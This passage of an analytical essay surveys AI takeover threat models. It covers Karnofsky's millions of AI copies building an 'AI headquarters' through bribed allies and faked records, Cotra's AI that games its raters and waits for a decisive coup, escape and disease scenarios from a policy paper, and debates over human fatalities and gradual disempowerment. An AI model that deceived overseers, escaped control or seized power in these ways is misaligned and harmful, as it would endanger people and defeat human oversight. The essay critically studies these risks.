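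Readers also argued about where the idea came from. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" seems to be Yudkowsky's own, but he had cited earlier writing on medical nanorobots and didn't claim to have invented the concept. Others questioned his understanding of materials. He had argued that biological structures are weak because strong chemical bonds join their large molecules at only a few points, like thick steel beams held together by small welds, and he gave the lignin in wood as an example. *Re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* answers that wood gets its strength mainly from cellulose fibres set in lignin. The bonds between the fibres are individually weak, but they hold well enough because they act over a large area. The better biological materials already are, the less advantage a machine made of diamond would have.

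Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the example was never a prediction. He calls it his "lower-bound model" of how an AI would kill everyone. The reasoning is that if a human can think of a plan that would work, a much more intelligent system can do at least as well, and will probably find a better plan that no human has thought of. On this view, showing that one plan fails doesn't show that the system is safe.

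Commenters on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* debated this using an imaginary ship. One side imagined that Alice publishes a 43-point case that MacGyver, the television hero who improvises gadgets from everyday objects, will sink the ship. She discusses his abilities in point 2, and disproving one of her examples would leave most of her case intact. The other side imagined someone who warns that a lone saboteur will sink the ship and, whenever asked how, answers that he will blow up the boiler. If a lone saboteur can't blow up the boiler, people have at least some reason to worry less.

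The second reader has the better argument about this example. A plan sets a lower bound only if it would work. If diamondoid bacteria can't be made, the example doesn't show the least an AI could do, and Yudkowsky is left with his general claim that a sufficiently powerful mind would find some way. That claim may well be true, but he was using the example as evidence for it, since he wrote that the known lower bounds for nanotechnology were "sufficient to carry the point".

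The objection from titotal doesn't apply to plans that use less exotic technology, and the two best-known stories of early 2025 rely on disease. People who defend the general claim often say that one can predict that a stronger chess player will win without predicting the moves. Critics answer that nobody can test such a claim. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his 2025 book with Soares.

### Karnofsky's 300 million workers

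*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Karnofsky published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were a great many of them and they worked together. Karnofsky also summarises the usual case, in which a superintelligence invents weapons that overpower every army. He thinks many readers may find that case convincing, but that the danger doesn't depend on it.

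He thinks there would be many copies because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. With the same amount, the developer could run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions.

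Karnofsky took these numbers from a report by Cotra and adjusted them for a world in which such an AI arrives around 2036. They are rough. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, which is closer to the report's central estimate, the same hardware would support only about 30 million copies. But he notes that using the report's central estimates throughout would give a larger population than his, and in either case the total could grow quickly.

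An argument based on the number of AI systems is easier for readers to accept than one based on nanotechnology, because people know roughly what large numbers of skilled workers can do, but nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent. Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would find that alarming should also be alarmed by a large population of AI systems without bodies.

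In an appendix, Karnofsky responds to the objection that people could switch off the servers by explaining how the systems might get an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run computers and factories in safety. They might recruit human allies through bribes, threats or promises and have them rent the property. They might fake a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing their normal work. If they already operated military drones, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government. Eventually the headquarters might be dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He also thinks a world that deliberately ran very few AI systems might be no safer, because a single escaped system would find plenty of unused computing power and could multiply.

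He then says the systems might win by building overwhelming amounts of military equipment, taking control of computers worldwide, developing extremely powerful weapons such as bioweapons, or combining these. He doesn't choose between them. In one footnote he mentions a "speculative, illustrative possibility" that he left out because it wasn't in good enough shape even for a footnote.

He doesn't describe what happens to people either. By "defeat" he means that everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and he is arguing only that AI could win, so he doesn't need to say which. Enslaving or containing people would suit systems that still needed human workers, as 300 million programs without robots would. In a long interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he still based his argument on AI no smarter than people, and part of the discussion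 was about how misaligned AI might not kill everybody.

The weak point in his post is coordination. He asks readers to assume that AI systems all over the world will work together against people, and leaves the reason for later posts. He says only that they would have many ways to coordinate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. Ngo had already asked Christiano why so many separate systems would turn on people together. If they didn't, many would be fighting on the human side, and the total number of AI systems would be a poor guide to who would win.

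### Cotra's coup

Karnofsky argued that AI could defeat humanity but set aside the question of why it would try. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) assumes that capability and explains why ordinary training might lead the AI to use it.

In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains an AI called Alex to do scientific research. People rate Alex's work, and training strengthens whatever earned a high rating. Cotra makes three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce an AI that can do frontier science by itself, and that companies take only the most obvious safety measures. She thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if all three hold. She doesn't claim that companies will be this careless, and she calls the exact story "very unlikely".

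The raters sometimes score a false or flattering answer above an honest one, and Alex understands its training well enough to know when they will. Training therefore favours what Cotra calls "playing the training game", behaving well wherever people can check and deceiving them wherever that brings more reward. This does limited harm in the laboratory, but Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to work. They do research so quickly that the company's staff are like someone from 1700 watching a speeded-up film of everything up to 2022. The staff can reward only broad results, such as profits. Eventually Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by earning them.

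If Alex tries to seize power too early and fails, Magma gives the attempt a large negative reward, and Alex learns to avoid any move that people could detect in time to punish. Alex still has reason to attempt a "swift and decisive coup", because afterwards nobody could punish it. Cotra's story therefore also ends in a sudden attack by an AI that had behaved perfectly until then. Yudkowsky's AI works out for itself that it should wait, whereas Alex learns to wait because Magma punishes early attempts.

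Cotra's essay runs to many thousands of words but doesn't describe the coup, name a weapon or give a death toll. She presents killing as one option among several, writing that Alex would defend itself against people trying to regain control, "including by eliminating them".

What happens to everyone else depends on what Alex has learned to want, and several of the possible futures leave survivors in grim conditions. If Alex wants a high number in one of Magma's computers, it needs the data centre but not the staff. If it wants certain people to enter that number, it can take them hostage and force them to do so. If it wants people to believe that it is doing a good job, it has to keep at least some of them alive, but it might show them faked records, drug them, operate on their brains or kill the less gullible ones. Alex might also have a quite different motive, or moral limits that lead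 it to avoid too much collateral damage.

### A government paper keeps the last step open

Two years later a similar story appeared in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a paper written for policymakers. The paper examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI emergency: an AI that escapes control, a foreign power that steals an AI, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

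In the first scenario, an AI company's previous model made the company's research two or three times as fast, and early estimates suggest the new one will make it ten times as fast. The new model can tell when people are testing it, and the safety team fears that it will soon be able to break out of the company's systems. The team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful competitor might overtake them. Over days to months, the model becomes far more intelligent than the best human scientists. Earlier versions of it have designed most of the safeguards meant to control it. It persuades the company to give it more computing power, and attempts a takeover once it is confident of winning.

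The takeover story is two paragraphs long. AI systems design weapons that people don't understand, such as self-replicating drones, and the government feels it has to deploy them to keep up with its adversaries. The weapons eventually act on their own to overpower humanity. As a first step, a smaller AI running in a remote data centre might release a new disease disguised as a natural outbreak or a terrorist attack. Further pandemics and famine could then "significantly reduce the human population". The text doesn't say that anyone intends to kill everyone, or that everyone dies.

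They also have the disease spread before the AI is industrially self-sufficient. Their AI researches robotics, nanomachines and chip manufacturing to rebuild the infrastructure it needs after the takeover. It therefore takes the risk that Cotra later described.

Wasil and colleagues immediately say that this particular scenario "seems quite unlikely" on its own. They expect such a capable system to find a more sophisticated plan, perhaps starting a war between great powers, or using nanomachines to assassinate most human leaders at once and then defeating the armies. The second idea resembles Yudkowsky's attack, but it leaves most people alive, at least at first. In a footnote they call the exact nature of a takeover attempt "a topic of much uncertainty" and list other possibilities, including cyberattacks on infrastructure and a gradual accumulation of resources through the economy. They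 describe the AI's goals as "still unknown".

The authors can be vague here because they want the government to act much earlier. They argue that the best time to intervene is before AI systems begin improving themselves rapidly, and the rest of the scenario covers how officials would notice this and respond. Their proposals include regular interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline for whistleblowers and, within 48 hours of the first warning signs, a halt to the system's development and a meeting of AI and national security experts. None of these measures depends on whether the AI would have used a disease, drones or a war. But officials would have to believe that an AI could win before they halted a leading company's work within two days, and two paragraphs of events that the authors themselves consider unlikely may not persuade them.

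## 2023 to 2025: the dispute over whether a victorious AI would kill people

Karnofsky and Cotra left open what an AI would do with people after defeating them. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and later co-author, argued that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them. Paul Christiano disagreed in a long comment under the post. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to quantify the risk to human life in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), a post on its blog. All three think a takeover would be a disaster, but they disagree about how likely it is to kill everyone.

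### Why an indifferent AI would kill

One of Soares's arguments assumes that the AI has goals it can pursue further with more matter and energy, that people and their surroundings contain some of both, and that collecting these resources takes less matter and energy than it yields. If nothing in the AI's goals counts against killing, it collects them. Soares recalled, without rechecking the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area. The extra energy might let the AI launch its space probes a little sooner and get to a few more galaxies before they move out of reach.

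An obvious objection is that the sun and the asteroids hold far more energy than Earth's plants and animals. Soares answers that an indifferent AI can take both. Taking the sun's energy would kill people anyway, because a Dyson sphere would block the light and Earth would freeze.

Soares also repeats Yudkowsky's point that survivors could build a rival AI. The victorious AI could watch everyone forever to prevent this, but Soares thinks killing them would be easier than designing surveillance that clever people couldn't evade. One commenter doubted this, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each human would use few resources compared with the food and energy the human needs. That seems right for an AI with plenty of spare robots. An AI that has only just won, and still depends on human workers or a few factories, might find the guards much harder to provide.

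People could also die as a side effect of industry, even if the AI didn't want their atoms or fear what they might build. This would happen if the economy grew fast enough to ruin the human habitat and the AI neither slowed the growth nor provided shelter. Christiano thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was more important and easier to believe than the Dyson sphere. Greenblatt's examples include boiling the oceans and taking the biosphere apart for materials.

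Readers often object that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that people keep cows because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's atoms into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them too, but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

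### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano's first objection was that Soares hadn't said how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The largest drawback of sparing people would be delay, since the AI would have to expand more slowly to keep Earth habitable, and he expected a delay closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt similarly thought the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that the AI would lose well below a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

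If keeping everyone alive took a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI willing to give up a millionth would be offering a thousand times what was needed. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, a billionth of its spending is one two-hundredth of a cent. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend much more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. When survival takes so small a share, he argued, even a slight preference for or against it would matter more than the resources.

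People might not live pleasantly if an AI used so few resources to keep them alive. Greenblatt noted that an AI that cared only slightly about people might still boil the oceans while keeping them in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run the scans on computers, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. He calculated that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send someone $77 just because he can easily afford it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Earth is safe simply because space is big, but a weaker answer to Christiano, who argued that the AI might also have a motive to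 spare it.

A commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a more damaging objection. A billionth of everything might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, and an AI that cared slightly about people might still care more about the galaxy. The commenter gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. Unless the shopper also wants variety, they buy only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples.

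Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI gives up a tiny share of its resources however much it could do with them. He thought this was quite natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring scale. The objection shows that "a billionth" understates the requirement. If an AI adds up the value of everything it can make, it will spare people only if their survival is worth more to it than a galaxy. If it has something like a rule against killing, the size of the galaxy may not matter.

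### Whether an AI would care at all

Soares accepted from the start that an AI that cared about people would spare them. He argued that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thought the crux of the dispute was whether an AI would care even slightly, and complained that Soares's post didn't address it. He also thought Soares was much too confident, because minds form their preferences in messy ways and an AI could in many ways come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could see the chance of some concern being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

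He returned to the subject in a comment on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He measured an agent's "kindness" by the share of its resources it would spend on the preferences of whatever weaker agents happened to exist. He thought humanity as a whole would spend much more than a millionth. Soares answered that the idea was poorly defined, and that an AI could honour many versions of it without giving existing people anything they would want.

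Soares and Christiano were closer than this suggests. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expected the AI to improve on the original, much as people who set out to preserve nature might remove the suffering of wild animals and end up with something very different. He counted an optimised replacement for humanity as the death of humanity, so part of his disagreement with Christiano is about which outcomes count as killing.

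Greenblatt put more weight on how AI systems learn. Because their training data is full of information about people, he thought they were reasonably likely to pick up a small preference for respecting what existing people want, even if companies did no more alignment work than their businesses required. His critics answered that humans are only one example of a mind and that an AI formed under other conditions needn't share any particular human value. One of them added that if AIs picked up such respect so easily, alignment should be fairly easy too, because developers would only have to strengthen it. Another pointed out that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people, and that protecting every such species would take far more resources.

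In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned how much follows from an AI's motives being alien. He was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay. By his summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, and that the world such a system most wants would contain almost nothing people value. Carlsmith accepts that this could well happen with an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but he denies that all strange motives are dangerous in this way.

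The difference is whether a motive applies to outcomes or to actions. A person who refuses to lie won't say something if it is a lie, but they don't try to minimise the total number of lies in the world. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in odd cases but rules out the same lies wherever it matters. Such an AI would be alien but safe. A similar rule against killing would also avoid the problem of the galaxy, because the AI would never compare people with what it could build in their place.

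Carlsmith, however, aims to stop AI systems from seizing power in the first place. If an AI has taken over, its rules have already failed to prevent the takeover, so there is less reason to expect a rule against killing to hold. In an appendix, he discusses the sort of concern for others that Christiano had in mind. He agrees that a value system that gives some weight to what others want is an exception to the usual argument that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures. But he has some sympathy with the worry that this kind of niceness is a narrow target, and that human niceness arose from processes that AI training won't repeat.

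### Payment from somebody else

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if somebody else would pay for it. In the simplest version, the AI might expect to meet an alien civilisation one day and keep some humans, or records of them, to sell. Soares found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states for this purpose, and the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* keeps brain scans.

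The stranger versions don't require the parties to meet. In acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. Christiano gave the example of a civilisation that survived its own AI. It could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat their humans kindly. An AI that had really won couldn't be certain that it wasn't in such a simulation. If being kind took only a billionth of its resources, even a small chance of the reward might make it worthwhile.

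Greenblatt's estimates depend heavily on this reasoning. When asked, he suggested that about 60 per cent of his hope came from trade and 40 per cent from AI systems that care about people for their own reasons. Soares said that one form of the reasoning had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would have any of these reasons to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and attributed most of that to aliens.

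Even if buyers exist, they may not want what people want. One critic suggested that some might prefer to have a frozen copy of humanity rather than a living one, or to keep people in a pleasant zoo, and might regard human wishes roughly as humans regard the wishes of trees. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would consider as bad as death. The largest part of his case for survival is the hardest to check, because nobody has any evidence about who the buyers are.

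### Why slight concern fails during the struggle

The arguments above assume that the AI has already won. While the outcome is still uncertain, killing people may improve its chances of winning, and it has far more at stake than a billionth of its resources.

Suppose an AI values human survival at a millionth of everything it could gain by winning. It has one plan that kills nobody and works 98 per cent of the time, and another that kills everyone and works 99 per cent of the time. On average, the deadly plan gains it an extra hundredth of everything and loses it at most a millionth. The gain is about ten thousand times the loss, so the AI chooses the deadly plan. To choose the plan that kills nobody, it would have to value human survival at roughly a hundredth of everything, which is ten million times the concern that would be enough to make it spare people after victory.

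An AI has less reason to kill people if it is so strong that killing them barely affects its chances of success. Christiano thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to below one in a billion. He was more worried about weaker systems, which might kill people to carry out threats meant to make them back down, or because they had no other reliable way to make people harmless.

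Greenblatt worries most about war between AI systems. Expanding a few days faster would gain AI society as a whole almost nothing, but in a war those days could decide which side gets most of the resources, so no side can risk waiting while people move into shelters. He also lists other reasons why an AI's slight concern for people might not be enough to save them. AI systems that can't coordinate might race each other to build industry, and an AI that cares mainly about the near future might consider a month's delay a serious loss. He adds that an AI might never get round to protecting people, as human organisations rarely do a good job of tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work.

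The number of people a takeover would kill is a separate question from whether the AI would mind killing them. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt argued that coups are surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. Several readers objected that coup leaders need a population to rule and an AI doesn't. He answered that rulers of mineral-rich countries also need very few of their citizens. One reader responded that even these rulers avoid massacres for fear of sanctions, which wouldn't worry an AI.

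Greenblatt drew a better argument from *AI 2027*. He noted that by the time the AI in the race ending kills people, their deaths make almost no difference to its chances. Mass killing at any earlier point would have provoked a stronger response, when the AI could instead have kept gaining power quietly. This supports his position on the takeover itself, although the people in the story still die. One reader considered a large nuclear exchange the quickest route to power for an AI with enough working robots. Greenblatt thought such an exchange would probably kill fewer than a quarter of all people.

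### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, about 50 per cent of people then living will die, averaged across possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. He puts the chance of human extinction after such a takeover at about 25 per cent. His definition of death includes changing people against their will so drastically that they become someone else, and copying their minds into computers if they would object on reflection. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

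| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | About 25% of people in expectation | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% of people in expectation | About 25% |

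Greenblatt's estimate for industry starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive, whether from its own goals or from trade. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason isn't enough, which leaves people safe from industry in roughly 70 per cent of cases. He raises this to about 75 per cent because the AI might care much more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly.

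He estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, with large numbers dying in many of these futures. This adds roughly 25 points, bringing the total expected death toll to about 50 per cent of people.

The 85 per cent figure matters most and is the least secure. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would care enough for their own reasons at 35 per cent, and the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at 75 per cent. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84 per cent. But the 75 per cent applies only if the systems care about such trades and nobody offers them more for a different outcome. Greenblatt also agreed that the two numbers tend to rise and fall together. By then he had become somewhat less optimistic, and he put the chance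 that industry would kill more than half of humanity at 35 per cent.

He had changed his estimates before. In 2023, commenting on Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first estimate to about 20 per cent. He called the 2025 notes "pretty low-effort" and regretted that LessWrong had featured them instead of something better. The numbers are mainly useful for seeing which assumption a reader would have to change to reach a different answer.

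Greenblatt doesn't think the answer should change what people do, since he considers a takeover worth great effort to prevent whether it would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people. A commenter under Soares's post argued that it would be deceptive to tell people that death is nearly certain without good grounds for believing it, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said he hadn't thought deeply about the alternatives, but every plausible future he could see after such a takeover involved something he would call death.

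*John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) disputes the middle of Greenblatt's range. Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction, because people would fight back as the oceans boiled, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed, little would protect the survivors. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a few kill around half the people. His argument weakens the distinction between deaths from industry and deaths from the struggle, since careless industrial growth could start a new struggle after the AI seemed to have won.

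Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that AI leaves humanity extinct or reduced to a few people in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. From these he calculates that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people in expectation. This follows only if nearly all of the 63 per cent consists of futures without a takeover. The calculation therefore assumes that a takeover that kills hardly anyone, the possibility Christiano and Greenblatt were defending, is very unlikely.

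## Early 2025: institutions that stop needing people

Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt disagreed about what an AI would do with people after defeating them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system ever tried to seize power. They add that this could plausibly lead to extinction. Christiano's Part I and Critch's production web had described parts of the same process, but Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions have looked after people at all.

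### What institutions have needed people for

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people partly steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But it argues that another influence matters more: no economy, culture or state has ever been able to run without people, so each has had to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy, culture or state without it.

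In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People in rich places mostly have money to spend because somebody pays them to work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do the harder ones too. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that let AI decide, and a firm can copy an AI but not an experienced worker. Employers and students would stop investing in skills that machines might soon have, which would make the machines more necessary. The paper includes a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, people could learn little about what was coming from good wages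 in the early years.

Culture has depended on people as hosts for its beliefs and customs, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to disappear along with them. If AI systems came to write, recommend and consume most of culture, an ideology could spread without human believers, and harming people would no longer limit its spread. The paper's example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same character. But people did much of the spreading, and little harm came of it, so Sydney is weak evidence that culture could spread without them.

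States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical work arguing that governments built schools and extended political rights because they needed educated workers and willing armies. Dictators depend on people too, since police can refuse an order and a desperate population can revolt. AI could bring in revenue, watch the population and fight. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws. In the paper's "final state", citizens are "struggling to maintain basic autonomy and dignity within their own societies".

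None of this requires an AI that seeks power. Each system may do exactly the job its owner gave it, while companies pursue profits, states compete with rivals, and individuals choose the better adviser or the more patient companion. The AI's eventual goals hardly matter here, unlike in Yudkowsky's and Cotra's accounts.

### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on one institution to protect them from another, because the influence institutions have on each other can just as easily work against people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway both governments and public attitudes.

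Measures to protect people can also backfire. If wages vanish and the government pays everyone a basic income instead, people can eat, but they now depend on the government for money, while the government depends on taxes from AI companies. This gives the government leverage over people and removes the leverage they had as taxpayers. If they then let the government regulate culture to protect them from manipulative AI, they depend on it even more.

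In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complained that people kept moving this problem around, as in a shell game. When he said that workers would lose their economic power, they answered that the state would redistribute. When he explained why the state might stop serving its citizens, they answered that democratic values would restrain it. When he raised doubts about culture, they went back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself but relies on an institution that the same change is weakening.

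He also suspected that researchers were avoiding the argument, partly because their employers and funders gave them little reason to pursue it. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that most people hear a short summary and think it is wrong. The commenter expected faster progress and more concentrated power than the paper describes. Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most in worlds where no AI quickly takes control first.

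### From losing influence to dying

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, living on dividends, welfare or a basic income, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

Only absolute disempowerment could kill everyone, and *Gradual Disempowerment* says less about how it would. According to the summary, disempowerment would be global and permanent, and human flourishing takes substantial resources. Later, "even basic self-preservation and sustenance may become unfeasible". In other passages people are still alive. One compares them to cattle that are fed and housed on an industrial farm, and another imagines them with plentiful drugs and virtual entertainment. The conclusion mentions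 an existential catastrophe but not extinction. The most definite prediction of death in the paper is a quotation from Critch, who wrote in 2024 that he saw an additional 50 per cent chance of people gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thought this would most likely happen in the 2030s, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. This forecast is one researcher's judgment, and its dates don't follow from the mechanisms the paper describes.

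Powerlessness would become fatal only if dividends, welfare and help from relatives failed along with wages, since children and pensioners already live without wages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the process as a flowchart from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who can't afford basic survival needs. Much of its suggested remedy is to make sure that people's needs are met.

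Food would also have to become scarce or expensive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen because land, energy and raw materials are limited, so AI businesses could outbid people for them even as other goods got cheaper. This could happen even though an economy full of robots could presumably grow food very cheaply. Suppliers might also stop serving human customers who had little to spend. A person on a small fixed income could then have plenty of entertainment but too little food.

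Even so, people who owned farmland could grow their own food unless somebody took the land or taxed them until they had to give it up. The paper cites Korinek and Stiglitz, two economists who suggested in 2018 that people might become too weak to preserve their property rights. Market prices alone wouldn't bring this about. Somebody would have to use force against the owners, or a government would have to stop protecting them from it, and the paper doesn't describe either in detail.

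Finally, all this would have to happen everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that gave up the benefits of AI would become weaker than those that didn't. That explains why such countries might lose wars or markets, but extinction would also require somebody to kill all their inhabitants.

People still doing useful work would probably survive until industry can run without them. If Lee is right about how long that will take, the last stage is a long way off even if offices automate quickly. People without useful jobs could be in danger sooner.

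People could also die out without going hungry, if machines were so entertaining that hardly anyone had children. A commenter on *A Medium Scenario*, another gradual story, doubted this and was more worried about overpopulation. The commenter argued that many people have few children today because they lack time or money, and that a rich automated economy would give them both.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction, one in which people may remain numerous and prosperous. It represents their influence as a number from 0 to 1, which depends on moral judgments about which kinds of influence matter. Disempowerment is permanent only if this number is low and people have lost every realistic means of getting their influence back. By this standard, *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a fairly detailed case that people would have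 little influence and a weaker case that the loss would be permanent, and it only sketches a case that they would die.

### A world of 4.5 trillion workers

One reader of Kulveit's post wanted an ambitious and partly arbitrary picture of how its abstract argument might work out in practice. L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, published something close to this in February 2025. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, people lose control of the world even though they learn to control the goals of AI systems and no AI attacks anybody.

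In 2033, factories ship 40 million humanoid robots, which do the work of about 80 million people. By 2040 the robots do as much work as 4.5 trillion people would, and the world's manufacturing output is more than a thousand times what it was in 2025. In the United States, a new law bars robotics companies from selling services directly to consumers, so that ordinary people can borrow money, buy robots and run a local plumbing business, where the robots do the plumbing and an AI does the planning and the accounts. But well-connected families soon get most of the licences. In the European Union, nearly everyone lives on state payments in return for taking part in elaborate rituals and bureaucracies. China's government holds living standards flat while it builds robots. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks.

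Some governments do kill people. North Korea lets a large part of its population starve and sterilises the rest, except for about 10,000 senior officials, who continue to rule over an AI economy and a robot army. Elsewhere, rulers with robot bodyguards murder civilians for amusement. Both superpowers worry less than they otherwise would about engineered pandemics, because a disease that killed most of the population would no longer threaten the regime. These examples fill in part of what *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out, which is that a government that doesn't need its people may starve them deliberately or make less effort to protect them.

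Most people survive because some powerful people still want them to. After the famine in North Korea and an internal power struggle, the Chinese Communist Party guarantees that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese, free to have children and living comfortably. In the comments, L Rudolf L explained that how leaders see themselves matters most. American leaders think of themselves as freedom-loving, and Chinese leaders care about the continuity of their civilisation. He compared this to eighteenth-century Britain, where, he had read, opposition to slavery came more from Britons' pride in being a free people than from arguments about the welfare of slaves.

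The guarantee names only Han Chinese. By 2040, machines run Xinjiang with no human involvement, and the passage doesn't describe what has happened to the millions of people who live there today. American leaders also feel less obligation to the public as the 2030s go on, because they know they no longer depend on it.

Economic growth helps more. Governments struggle to spend more than 1 per cent of their resources on people, but once output has grown a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it is ten times the original total. L Rudolf L therefore expects material comfort for everyone within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues would object that growth in factory goods doesn't create more farmland. L Rudolf L avoids this problem by having the machines spread mainly across deserts, Antarctica and Mars. One commenter expected robots to multiply far faster than they do in the story, where the robot economy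 takes decades to cover Mars. Faster growth would leave less time for the political promises that keep people alive.

### Owners and obedient AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if they own the companies that own the AI. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out with most of the wealth. The comparison supports their argument about influence but not about survival, because the landowners did not starve.

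A commenter on Kulveit's post argued that AI systems wouldn't get strong property rights until somebody had aligned them, because an AI with rights would be more expensive to use. People would therefore still own what AI produced. But the commenter had only a handful of owners in mind and did not guarantee that anyone else would survive. Another reader, who broadly agreed with Kulveit, also expected only a few people to remain, perhaps five permanently drugged and one transformed by AI into something obsessed with growth.

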